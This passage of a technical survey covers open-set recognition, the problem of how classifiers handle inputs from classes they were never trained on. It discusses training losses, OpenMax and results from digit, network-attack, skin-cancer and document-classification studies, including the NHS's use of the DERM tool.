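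The first column of the table is less reliable than the others because the test contained only 10,032 Devanagari characters. A rate of 0.01% allows one mistake, so a few unusual characters could change the result. At 1%, the threshold depends on about 100 characters. The methods ranked in the same order on letters in printed typefaces, labelling 34%, 72%, 86% and 90% of digits correctly at a rate of 0.1%. Colour photographs were easier to reject, and even the ordinary network labelled 86% of digits correctly at the same rate.

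### How the two losses work

For a digit, the entropic open-set loss is the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For a background example, it is minus the average log probability over all C classes:

loss = −(1/C) × sum of log(p of class k) over all classes

The loss has a minimum of log C, which it reaches only when all the probabilities are equal. This is because the probabilities add up to one, so their average is always 1/C, and the average of their logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of that average. With two classes and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at 50/50 and 1.52 at 95/5.

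The slope of the loss with respect to a class's logit is that class's probability minus 1/C, where C is the number of classes. If a two-class classifier gives a background text probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the slopes are 0.45 and −0.45, so a training step lowers the larger logit and raises the smaller one. Both slopes are zero when the logits are equal, whatever their size.

The Objectosphere loss also controls the size of the features from which the network computes its logits. If the final layer only multiplies the features by weights and adds no constants, features of zero produce logits of zero and therefore equal probabilities. But large features can also produce equal logits if their contributions happen to cancel, and a small change to such an input could then tip the network towards one class. To prevent this, the Objectosphere loss adds a penalty based on the length of the feature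 vector F:

- for a background example, λ × length(F)²
- for a digit, λ × (ξ − length(F))² if the length is below ξ, and nothing otherwise

The developer chooses the minimum length ξ and the weight λ. If ξ is 50, a digit of length 40 has a penalty of 100λ and a letter of length 3 has a penalty of 9λ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing these settings by training on half of the background classes and testing on the other half, which takes extra computation.

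The new losses exaggerated an existing difference between the network's responses to digits and to Devanagari. In the network trained only on digits, the average feature length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari. The averages were 50 and 1.5 with the entropic open-set loss, and 77 and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss. Average entropy on Devanagari rose about sixfold with either loss. Compared with the entropic open-set loss, the Objectosphere loss increased the gap in length but hardly changed the ratio, and from some random starting points it did no better or did worse. But this network had only two features, and feature length proved more useful in a larger network.

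Feature length might also separate the bus timetable from the mixed review, which both get about 50/50 when equal probabilities are the training target. Under the Objectosphere loss, the review should have long features and the timetable short ones. The digit experiments didn't test this because they included no ambiguous inputs.

### Neutral examples in sentiment training

Sentiment researchers had applied a similar idea to a single attribute more than a decade earlier. Most researchers in the field trained classifiers only on clearly favourable and unfavourable texts. Koppel and Schler (2005), in *Using Neutral Examples for Learning Polarity*, argued that training should include neutral texts too, and reported better classification on two collections. The 2006 journal version, *The importance of neutral examples for learning sentiment*, gives two reasons: a classifier that learns only from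 the two extremes cannot classify neutral texts accurately, and neutral examples also help it tell positive texts from negative ones.

The second benefit is plausible because the classifier can learn from neutral texts which words carry no opinion. A few hundred timetables labelled neutral, for example, would teach it to ignore "express". Developers of lie detectors for language models have added fiction to the training data for a similar reason. But "neutral" is a broader category than "off-axis", because it can include a balanced review as well as a text with no opinion.

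### OpenMax: rejection without background examples

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced *OpenMax*, which adds an "unknown" probability to an already trained classifier. OpenMax uses the whole pattern of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, usually produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for baseballs. If an image gets a high logit for "hammerhead" without the rest of this pattern, OpenMax raises its "unknown" probability.

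For each class, the method first averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each of those images lies from its class average and keeps the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiments. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to these distances. The fitted curve converts a new image's distance from the class average into an estimated probability that the image is an outlier for that class.

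OpenMax moves part of each of the ten highest logits to a new "unknown" class. It moves more if the image is more likely to be an outlier, and less for classes further down the ranking. For example, if the two largest logits are 6 and 1, and OpenMax moves 70% of the first and none of the second, they become 1.8 and 1, and "unknown" gets 4.2. Softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99% before the change. Afterwards, the leading class has 8% and "unknown" has 88%. The system rejects an image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if no class reaches a threshold.

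Bendale and Boult tested a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes with 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 belonged to the trained classes, 15,000 showed objects from 360 other classes, and 15,000 were artificial patterns that earlier researchers had designed to make classifiers respond with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best threshold on softmax confidence. It did especially well on the artificial patterns, which rarely reproduce the expected relations among a thousand logits, but it was unlikely to reject close relatives of the trained classes, such as another kind of shark.

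OpenMax needs no background examples for training, but Bendale and Boult recommend using a sample of unknown images to choose its settings. In the digit experiments, it did much worse than the two new losses. It would probably have even less information to use in a sentiment classifier, which produces only two logits.

### Inputs unlike the background examples

Letters and Devanagari characters are both handwriting, so the digit results are evidence of protection against a closely related kind of input. Dhamija and colleagues also tested less similar pairs. Networks trained to reject letters were good at rejecting colour photographs, but networks trained to reject photographs gained no protection against letters. A network can separate photographs from digits by crude differences in colour and texture, which don't help it reject letters. To reject letters, it has to learn what distinguishes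 digits from other characters, and this also helps it reject photographs.

The choice of background examples also mattered in a larger network that recognised the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. Its background examples were photographs from half the categories of a related collection, CIFAR-100. The next table shows the share of familiar images it labelled correctly at a false positive rate of 1%. The last method in the table multiplies confidence by feature length.

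| Training and score | Objects from the other half | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Background class | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere loss, with feature length | 43.3% | 54.5% |

All four methods helped with new kinds of object, but far less than with Devanagari. On house numbers, the entropic open-set loss did worse than no background training at every false positive rate in the paper, which a developer who tested it only on objects would not have noticed.

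Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, varied the similarity more systematically. For each of three tasks of different difficulty, they divided ImageNet classes into known classes, background classes and classes that appeared only in the final test. The percentages in the table are the shares of known images labelled correctly when the classifier gives a label to 10% of the images from unseen classes.

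| Known classes | Background examples | Unseen classes | Softmax | Background class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 dog breeds | Other four-legged animals | Objects and food | 54.9% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| 30 hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 44.3% | 33.9% | 47.6% |
| 151 mixed classes | Similar mixed classes | Similar mixed classes | 54.0% | 54.3% | 56.8% |

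Both methods learned to reject new pictures of the background classes better than ordinary softmax did. Most of that advantage disappeared on classes missing from the training data. Adding a background class did worse than softmax on two of the three tasks, and the entropic loss improved results substantially only on the first task, where the unseen inputs were easy to distinguish from dogs. Palechor and colleagues conclude that neither method is ready for real use when the unseen classes resemble the known ones.

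Even the large gain may be partly due to how long the networks trained. The researchers also saved each network at the point where it best separated known from background images in a validation set. For the dog task, this meant stopping the ordinary network after 20 of 120 training rounds, when it labelled 66.4% of the known images correctly, compared with 68.3% for the entropic loss. Background examples were nearly as useful for deciding when to stop training as for the training itself.

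In the third task, average confidence on unseen classes fell from about 77% with softmax to 32% with the entropic loss, but the share of known images labelled correctly rose by less than three percentage points. The entropic loss also reduced confidence on known images, so the scores for the two groups still overlapped.

### Whether a more accurate classifier is enough

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether special methods are necessary. They compared how accurately classifiers labelled their known classes with how well they separated those classes from unseen ones, measured by AUROC. The correlation between the two was 0.95 on the standard small benchmarks. Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for unseen classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones.

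They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied versions of the training images and other standard techniques. On one benchmark, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, this raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.577 to 0.827. Using the largest logit instead gave 0.830, compared with 0.793 for the best published result from a specialised method. When they gave another leading method the same improved training, its average over six benchmarks was almost identical to the ordinary classifier's. Much of the reported progress from specialised methods may therefore have come from better training.

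The result is a good reason to improve the classifier before adding anything to it, but it doesn't show that background examples are unnecessary, because none of the main methods in the comparison used any. Vaze and colleagues argue that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence is a better warning. This explanation is incomplete because good calibration on reviews doesn't guarantee good calibration on a timetable, the weakness Li and colleagues emphasise. The smallest classifiers in the benchmarks had four classes, and the trend might not hold for a two-class classifier, which can reach high accuracy with very few features.

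Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that using a stronger network can lead a system to accept more of the unknown inputs that receive high confidence. They trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and tested them on 50 others. Replacing an older image network, ResNet50, with the stronger DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among aircraft of unseen types that received at least 90% confidence, the share accepted rose from 48.4% to 86.9%.

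The second measure excludes every unseen aircraft with lower confidence, so it does not show the total share accepted, which was 31.1% with DINOv2. The older network also classified known aircraft so poorly that the comparison is weak evidence about how two good classifiers would differ. These findings are compatible with Vaze and colleagues' because a classifier can rank most unseen inputs better and still assign very high confidence to the few that closely resemble a known class.

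Chen and colleagues propose accepting an image only if there is enough evidence for the predicted class. The check is based on how close the image is to training examples of that class, whether another class is about as close, which classes its nearest neighbours belong to, and how far it is from the class centre. The weakest of these four results is used as the score, so a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. The system combines this score with a measure of how unusual the features are overall.

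The researchers compared this check with softmax confidence at thresholds that rejected the same share of known images. On birds, the check accepted 19.8% of the confidently classified unseen species, compared with 26.1% for softmax, but it accepted more of the unseen birds overall (11.6% against 9.7%). On aircraft, it accepted fewer of both the confidently classified unseen images (7.1% against 32.6%) and the unseen images overall (8.8% against 11.6%), though at thresholds that also rejected 70% of the known aircraft. The check suits an operator who is most worried about confident errors, perhaps because people review the less certain labels. The overall rate matters more to an operator who acts on every accepted label.

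### Network attacks missing from the training data

A network security study shows how much can depend on the dataset. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained small networks on records of internet connections. One output estimates whether a connection is an attack, and another names the type of attack or calls the connection normal. The second output abstains if its highest probability is below a threshold. To imitate a new threat, Santillana left one attack type out of the training data and tested the network on it, repeating this for each type.

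A new type of attack is on-axis for the first output and off-axis for the second, so the classifier should flag it as an attack but decline to name it. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, the first output ranked attacks of every missing type well above normal traffic, with AUROCs from 0.85 to above 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, the second output abstained on only 37.5% of the new attacks on average and gave 55.0% the name of a different attack. At a threshold of 0.99, it abstained on 97.3% and misnamed 0.66%. These figures cover only the new attacks, so they do not measure how many familiar ones the stricter threshold would leave unnamed.

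On the other dataset, CIC-IDS2017, no threshold worked. The network classified 94.5% of the new attacks as normal traffic, usually with a confidence indistinguishable from 1. Raising the threshold to 0.99 made it abstain on only 17.8%. The first output also did poorly on port scans, in which an attacker tries many entry points to a system. Its AUROC for them was 0.43, worse than chance. The network processes only one connection at a time, and a single connection in a port scan can look just like an ordinary one.

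Santillana then assumed that analysts had identified some of the new attacks and added them to the training data as background examples, with equal probabilities as the target. On UNSW-NB15, abstention at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 37.5% to 87.9%, and wrong attack names fell from 55.0% to 9.2%, with almost no loss on the familiar types. Artificial background examples, made by adding random noise to familiar connections, left abstention at 35.4%. The improvement therefore came from training on the new attacks themselves, so it isn't evidence of protection against the next unknown type. On CIC-IDS2017, the same training didn't make the second output abstain at all, but it raised the first output's AUROC for port scans to 0.99.

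A third experiment used a trained "unknown" class. The dataset, EMBER2024, contains software files, and 2.19 million of its training files were labelled as having no known malware family. Santillana trained the classifier on earlier weeks and tested it on later ones, when some families had changed. It recognised only 12.9% of the files from one altered family, Wacatac, but assigned 85% to "unknown", so it gave very few of them another family's name. A threshold can only use the uncertainty in an ordinary classifier's output, whereas this classifier had learned what "unknown" files look like from a large and varied sample. The datasets differ too much to show which approach would work better on the same data.

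Offering an "unknown" option achieves little without such training. Santillana also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers multiple-choice questions about data it wasn't specifically trained on. Jev was very poor at naming attacks, but it chose "unknown" for only 0.35% of connections when that was an option.

Adding the trained rejection class lowered the average score for naming known malware families from 0.867 to 0.755, on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison leaves out files whose true label is "unknown", so it counts the known files that the class wrongly absorbs but not the unknown ones it catches. Koppel and Schler had found that neutral examples improved the distinction between positive and negative texts, so a rejection class does not always worsen results for the other classes.

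## Skin cancer classifiers shown diseases they were not trained on

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a competition that tested both thresholds and background examples on a medical task. Entrants received 25,331 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin with surface reflections removed. Each image showed one of eight conditions. Three were cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), one was the precancerous actinic keratosis, and four, including ordinary moles, were benign. The 8,238 test images also included other conditions, which ISIC (2019) asked entrants to put in a ninth category, "none of the others".

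Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed the entries of 64 teams. The test images included conditions the algorithms had not been trained on, which belonged in a ninth category. Most of these conditions were scars or inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, and the rest were infections, benign growths and normal variations in skin colour. Across all submissions, the median share of these images put in the ninth category was 1%. The top 25 algorithms averaged 11%, the rate expected from random guessing among nine categories.

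In the study, 18 dermatologists also labelled test images in batches of 30. About five images in each batch showed conditions the algorithms had not been trained on. The table gives the share of images that people and algorithms labelled correctly.

| Condition | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
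| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Moles | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesions | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Untrained conditions | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms beat the dermatologists on five of the eight trained conditions, while the average algorithm clearly beat them only on basal cell carcinoma and moles. On untrained conditions, the top three did even worse than the average algorithm.

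The dermatologists' 26% is also poor, though the test put them at a disadvantage. They had practised on images from the training set, which included none of the untrained conditions, and nobody had told them how common those conditions would be. They also saw only photographs, whereas in a clinic they could have asked a patient whether a pink mark was an old scar.

### False flags and biopsies

The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the images of conditions they were not trained on as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. They labelled scars as basal cell carcinoma 44% of the time and normal variations in skin colour as melanoma 31% of the time. Combalia and colleagues suggest that colour explains many of the errors, because basal cell carcinomas are pink and so were most of the lesions from untrained conditions. Pinkness may help to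 distinguish basal cell carcinoma from the other seven trained conditions, but not from scars.

A patch of psoriasis is off-axis for a classifier that names eight other conditions, but the correct answer to "is this cancer?" is still no. If the classifier labels it a dermatofibroma, which is benign, the diagnosis is wrong but there is no false alarm. A carcinoma label is a false flag, and may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and an anxious wait for the result.

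Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, each with one suspicious lesion. Of these, 60 have cancer, 740 have benign conditions that the classifier was trained on, and 200 have benign conditions that it wasn't trained on. The cancer rate matches the 6% given for urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments and devices to use. Assume that the classifier flags 90% of the cancers, 10% of the benign conditions it was trained on, and the other benign conditions at the 2019 rate.

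| Group | Patients | Flagged as cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 60 | 54 |
| Trained benign conditions | 740 | 74 |
| Untrained benign conditions | 200 | 94 |

Of the 222 flags, 54 are right, a precision of 24%. Without the patients whose diseases the classifier was not trained on, precision would be 42%. These patients make up a fifth of the clinic but receive more than half of the false flags. If every flag led to a biopsy, 94 of these patients would have an unnecessary one.

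This is hard to see from the classifier's overall accuracy. It is right about whether the patient has cancer in 826 of the 1,000 cases (83%). A developer who tested it only on the conditions it was trained on would report 90%.

ISIC ranked entrants by balanced accuracy, which is the share of images labelled correctly in each of nine categories, averaged across the categories. Untrained conditions were one category, so a team that ignored them completely lost at most one ninth of the score, or 11 percentage points. Labelling psoriasis as melanoma lowered the score as much as labelling it as a dermatofibroma. Untrained conditions also reduced accuracy less than a change in the source of the images did. Median balanced accuracy was 68% on images from Vienna, which earlier researchers had used as a benchmark, and 49% on more realistic images from Barcelona. Adding the untrained conditions to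 the Barcelona images lowered it to 42%.

The number of extra biopsies such a classifier would cause is uncertain, because a doctor who examines the patient could overrule many of the flags. The published comparison with dermatologists counts only the dermatologists' correct answers on conditions the classifier wasn't trained on, so it doesn't show how often they also mistook a scar for cancer.

### How teams tried to fill the ninth category

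*Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the winning team added a ninth training class of 353 background images of their own, showing healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. According to Combalia and colleagues, the system recognised only 1.6% of the images from outside its training classes.

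Its ninth-class score partly separated untrained images from trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.775, but was almost never the highest of the nine scores. A lower threshold for the ninth class would have caught more untrained images, but the team had no good way to choose one because the organisers had released no examples of the category. Gessert and colleagues left their own 353 images out of their validation tests because they didn't know whether the images resembled the real category. Their images of warts and cysts turned out to be a poor substitute for the eczema and scars in that category.

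In a second task, entrants could also use the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. This made the winning system worse at spotting conditions it had not been trained on. Its AUROC fell to 0.612, and the share of these conditions it recognised fell to zero. Gessert and colleagues think this happened because their 353 extra images came without patient details, so the network could learn that missing details meant the ninth class. They had tried to prevent this by deleting details at random from the other training images, but this apparently failed.

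The team's results also show that the failure lowered its score only a little. In the team's own tests, the system had a balanced accuracy of 72.5% on the eight conditions it was trained to recognize. Averaging in a ninth category with a score of zero gives 64.4%, close to the 63.6% that won the competition.

In *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy*, Pacheco, Ali and Trappenberg (2019), who came third in the image-only task, calculated the average and maximum entropy of their system's correct and incorrect predictions for each trained condition. They labelled a test image "unknown" if its entropy was above both averages and also above the midpoint between the two maxima. This rule rejected many images of the trained conditions. Melanomas resemble moles, and the two carcinomas resemble each other, so the system often divided its probability between two plausible diagnoses,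 which raised the entropy even though the condition was familiar.

Pacheco and colleagues added a check on whether the full set of probabilities for an image looked more like those from the system's past errors than those from its past successes. The revised method marked 7.0% of the test images as unknown with one combination of networks and 11.5% with another. Judging by the batches given to dermatologists, which were meant to mirror the test set, about 17% of the test images probably showed diseases the system was not trained on. Even if every rejection had been correct, the method would have missed a third or more of these images.

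The same team also trained a network to tell lesions from plain skin, after the organisers indicated on a forum that the ninth category contained only skin images. The network was 99% accurate on the team's own data but classified only 45 test images (0.5%) as plain skin, because the ninth category seldom contained it.

Later work suggests that better features alone would not have solved the problem. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (Torop, Ghimire and colleagues, 2021) treated two of the eight conditions as unknown and trained a network on unlabeled images of the other six. The best AUROC for detecting the two unknown conditions was 0.79 on the Vienna images and 0.64 on the Barcelona images. The features the network learned also distinguished Vienna images from Barcelona images, with an AUROC of about 0.95. A detector built on these features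 could therefore score a known disease photographed at another hospital as more unusual than an unknown disease photographed at the hospital that supplied the training images.

### The price of abstaining on a cancer

Rejecting more images would have reduced the false flags, but some of the rejected lesions would have been cancers. The top 25 algorithms assigned the ninth category, "none of the others", to 11% of images of conditions they were not trained on, such as scars and eczema. They also assigned it to 8.1% of squamous cell carcinomas, 3.7% of basal cell carcinomas and 2.8% of melanomas.

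The harm from abstaining depends on what happens to the patient next. If the patient gets an urgent review by a dermatologist, the abstention takes up the dermatologist's time. NICE puts the price of a remote review by NHS staff at £8.20, so reviewing all 200 patients in the example whose diseases were not in the training data would cost £1,640, provided the classifier could identify them. If the patient instead moves to a routine waiting list, a cancer may go untreated for months. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, so a clinic can apply it sensibly only after deciding where patients will go when the classifier abstains.

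Dermatologists' time may be a bigger constraint than money. NICE cites a 2021 count of 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England, with 159 full-time posts vacant. Every patient referred unnecessarily because a classifier raised a false flag or abstained competes for their time with people who have cancer or painful skin disease.

### Unsupported lesions in current tools

DERM, a classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics, can discharge patients from the NHS's urgent skin cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 25 NHS trusts in England already use it and that all 18 trusts in the South East region are introducing it from autumn 2026.

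DERM relies mainly on people to keep unsupported lesions away from the classifier. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) lists the exclusions that staff apply when they photograph a patient. These include rashes, eczema and infections, lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, open ulcers, and lesions under nails or on palms, soles, genitals and mucous membranes. Patients with excluded lesions stay on the urgent pathway, and a hospital dermatologist reviews their images. According to company data cited by NICE, about 25% of lesions on the pathway are ineligible. In separate studies, the figure ranged from 15.6% to 27.4%.

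Some eligible lesions also get no answer because the photograph is inadequate. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM handled at a hospital trust in North West England. For 208 of them (17%), the image was unsuitable and went to a human reviewer. In a study of a version called DERM+, described in HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), 82 of 1,074 lesions (8%) had images that failed the suitability check. If a quarter of lesions were ineligible and 17% of the rest had unsuitable images, DERM would give no answer for about 380 of every 1,000.

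A lesion that passes both checks must get one of seven labels, none of which means "unknown". DERM chooses the most dangerous label whose score exceeds a set threshold, so a lesion that is probably harmless still gets the label "melanoma" if its melanoma score is high enough. This makes false flags more common, but it can also protect patients whose cancers DERM has no label for. Thomas and colleagues found 19 such cancers, all rare. DERM labelled 16 of them melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, so the diagnoses were wrong but the patients were correctly referred. It labelled the other three benign. Two of these were melanomas beneath the skin with no visible change on the surface, and a later review judged them unsuitable for the service.

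The "benign" label is similarly limited because it covers six types of lesion. Clinical experts told NICE that patients with other harmless conditions may leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis. Someone with an inflammatory disease would then have to join a second waiting list for treatment, even though DERM correctly ruled out cancer.

DermaSensor, a handheld device for American doctors who are not dermatologists, also relies on its user to exclude unsupported lesions. Innolitics' *DEN230008*, a summary of the device's regulatory record, lists scars, palms, soles and rare skin cancers among the contraindications. A doctor can easily see that a lesion is on a palm, but usually can't know before diagnosis that it is a rare cancer.

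Published false-flag rates for these tools vary with which patients were studied. In the later version of DERM that Thomas and colleagues studied, 27% to 30% of lesions that needed no referral got a label that led to a referral. Earnshaw and colleagues found a rate of 79%, but only among lesions that doctors had thought suspicious enough to biopsy, which excludes the easy cases. The rate was 76% for DERM+ on similarly selected lesions, and DermaSensor's *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device* gives a figure equivalent to 79% for its main study. All these rates combine supported and unsupported conditions, so they can't show whether the tools handle unfamiliar lesions better than the 2019 algorithms did.

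Researchers disagree about whether a person should still check the lesions that DERM labels benign. Thomas and colleagues, several of whom worked for Skin Analytics, argue that the check is no longer necessary. With the later version of DERM, reviewers at two hospitals overruled 734 proposed discharges, and none of these patients was found to have cancer. Earnshaw and colleagues think it is too early to remove the check. In their study, human reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, and sent 80 of these patients to a dermatologist. Four had cancers that DERM had labelled benign. NICE gives a price of £17 for a second reading by the company's dermatologist, so 311 readings would cost about £5,300, or £1,300 for each cancer found, before the cost of appointments and biopsies. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider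 a second reading when they introduce DERM, and move to autonomous use once they are confident in how it works locally. For patients with black or brown skin, on whom there is less evidence, it recommends keeping the second reading throughout the three-year evaluation.

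## Document classifiers given documents of no known type

The skin cancer experiments raised the possibility that a classifier's confidence depends on where an image came from, so that it only appears to reject off-axis inputs. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested for this problem in classifiers that sort pages by document type. They kept the off-axis documents the same and changed the on-axis documents used for comparison.

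### Old scans, newer documents and documents of no type

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 page images of 16 document types, including letters, invoices, CVs and advertisements. The pages come from files that American tobacco companies released because of litigation. They date from roughly the 1950s to 2006, and nearly all are scans of paper. Of 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification on this collection alone. The highest published accuracy is 98.8%.

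The researchers collected two further sets of documents through web searches and from DocumentCloud, a public archive of government and legal files. Set N has 1,002 mostly newer documents that belong to 12 of the 16 types. The other four types had too few contemporary examples. Set O has 2,915 documents that belong to none of the types, such as court filings, sheet music, instruction guides and schedules. A court filing is off-axis for the document classifiers, as psoriasis was for the skin cancer classifiers.

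Larson and Leach then tested how well a classifier's confidence separates the original test pages from O, and how well it separates N from O. The second test is closer to actual use, where the documents a classifier should label are as unlike its training data as the ones it should decline.

They tested thirteen models trained on RVL-CDIP. Nine use only the page image, and five of these are older image networks. BERT and RoBERTa use only the text, LayoutLM uses the words and their positions, and LayoutLMv3 uses the image as well. The table gives results for some of them with softmax confidence, and for SigLIP 2, which was not trained on RVL-CDIP. The last column is the share of O that scores above a threshold that keeps 95% of N.

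| Model | Input | AUROC, test pages against O | AUROC, N against O | Share of O accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image | 0.874 | 0.624 | 92.5% |
| VGG-16 | Image | 0.889 | 0.661 | 89.2% |
| Donut | Image | 0.909 | 0.793 | 83.4% |
| BERT | Text | 0.859 | 0.841 | 75.2% |
| RoBERTa | Text | 0.868 | 0.838 | 69.3% |
| LayoutLM | Text and positions | 0.861 | 0.834 | 67.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, positions and image | 0.893 | 0.827 | 79.1% |
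| SigLIP 2 | Image | 0.673 | 0.916 | 37.0% |

On the first test, all thirteen trained models had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96, whether the score was softmax confidence or the energy score, which keeps the overall size of the logits. On the second test, the AUROCs of the five older image networks fell to between 0.59 and 0.67, not far above chance, while those of BERT, RoBERTa and LayoutLM changed by at most 0.03.

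### Confidence that follows the look of the page

Larson and Leach think the image models are confident about pages that look like the scanned tobacco files in RVL-CDIP. In the first test, the documents in O stand out because they are cleaner and more modern than those files. N is also clean and modern, so appearance no longer sets O apart in the second test.

The text models are a control because they don't use the appearance of the page. If the documents in N were hard to distinguish from those in O, the text models should have done much worse on the second test too.

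A second control is a set of four zero-shot models, which choose among the 16 type names without training on RVL-CDIP. With softmax confidence, they showed the opposite pattern, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.71 on the first test and 0.81 to 0.92 on the second. They labelled 44% to 56% of the old test pages correctly, compared with 83% to 93% of N, and were less confident about the old pages. This suggests that the trained models' good results on the first test came from their training on similar scans. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because two of the four models did better on the first test with the energy score.

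During the litigation, the parties stamped identification codes on the old pages, and about 92% of the pages have one. A classifier that used only features of the codes identified the right document type for 69% of pages, compared with about 6% by chance. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the AUROC on the first test fell by 0.02 to 0.08 for image models trained on pages with codes, but changed by less than 0.01 for the same kinds of model trained on pages without codes. Some of the first group's apparent ability to recognise off-axis documents therefore came from detecting that the code was missing.

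Scanner noise seems to matter less. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, the first study of N and O, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) added artificial scanner noise to the newer documents. The AUROC for six models changed only slightly, by between −0.014 and +0.029. If the models had relied on O's lack of specks and streaks, the noise should have made O harder to separate from the old test pages. The models may rely more on cues that this noise does not reproduce, such as typefaces, page layouts and the codes.

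Part of the drop on the second test occurs because the image models are bad at classifying N. The older networks labelled about 90% of the original test pages correctly but only 61% to 67% of N, whereas BERT, RoBERTa and LayoutLM labelled 87% to 91% of N correctly. Low confidence in a wrong label is useful to an operator, but it lowers the model's score on the second test because a misclassified invoice in N is still on-axis.

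Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested 13 networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, using pictures from 637 other classes as the off-axis inputs. Softmax confidence separated on-axis from off-axis inputs with an average AUROC of 0.80 when the on-axis inputs were ordinary ImageNet photographs. With sketches of the same thousand classes, the AUROC was 0.46, so a photograph of an unknown object received more confidence than a sketch of a known one more often than not. The AUROC rose to 0.77 when the task was to separate correctly labelled sketches from everything else, including mislabelled sketches, so much of the apparent failure was low confidence in wrong labels.

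Yang and colleagues also repeated the test on untrained networks with random weights. Several detection scores still separated blurred or noisy photographs from ordinary ones, although they were no better than chance at separating new objects from known ones. A score can therefore have a high AUROC because it responds to an image's appearance, even if it contains no information about the trained classes.

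### False acceptance at 95% retention

*False acceptance at 95% retention* is a more practical measure than AUROC for an operator, who has to choose a single threshold. The operator sets the threshold so that 95% of on-axis inputs score above it, then measures the share of off-axis inputs that also score above it.

With N as the on-axis set, the best of the thirteen models, LayoutLM with the energy score, still accepted 59.5% of O and had an AUROC of 0.858. At the threshold, it accepted about 952 of the 1,002 documents in N and about 1,734 of the 2,915 in O, so almost two thirds of the accepted documents have no correct label.

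The threshold helps even less when fewer documents in the stream belong to a known type. If 1,000 of 10,000 documents did, filtering at the same rates would raise their share only from 10% to 15%.

A classifier can have an AUROC above 0.8 and still produce such a poor result because the 95% threshold depends on the lowest-scoring on-axis documents. For example, if 80% of on-axis documents score higher than every off-axis document, and the scores of the other 20% are distributed exactly like the off-axis scores, the AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A threshold that keeps 95% of the on-axis documents must accept three quarters of that 20%, so it also accepts three quarters of the off-axis documents.

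If the operator in this example kept only 80% of the on-axis documents, the filter could reject every off-axis one. The same scores could therefore be very useful to an office whose staff can sort a fifth of its relevant documents by hand, but useless to one that needs nearly all of them sorted automatically. Retaining 95% may also be the wrong goal for a classifier as inaccurate as ResNet-50, which mislabels about a third of the new documents in N.

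On the first test, LayoutLM had almost the same AUROC with softmax confidence (0.861) as with the energy score (0.865). At 95% retention, however, it accepted 58% of O with softmax confidence and 83% with the energy score.

The threshold depends on which on-axis documents are used to set it. For ResNet-50 with softmax confidence, the threshold that keeps 95% of the old test pages accepts 67% of O, while the one that keeps 95% of N accepts 93%, so the second threshold must be lower. An operator who set the threshold on the old pages would therefore reject more than 5% of the newer documents, and would not learn this from the old pages. For BERT the figures are 83% and 75%, so a threshold set on the old pages would be looser than intended.

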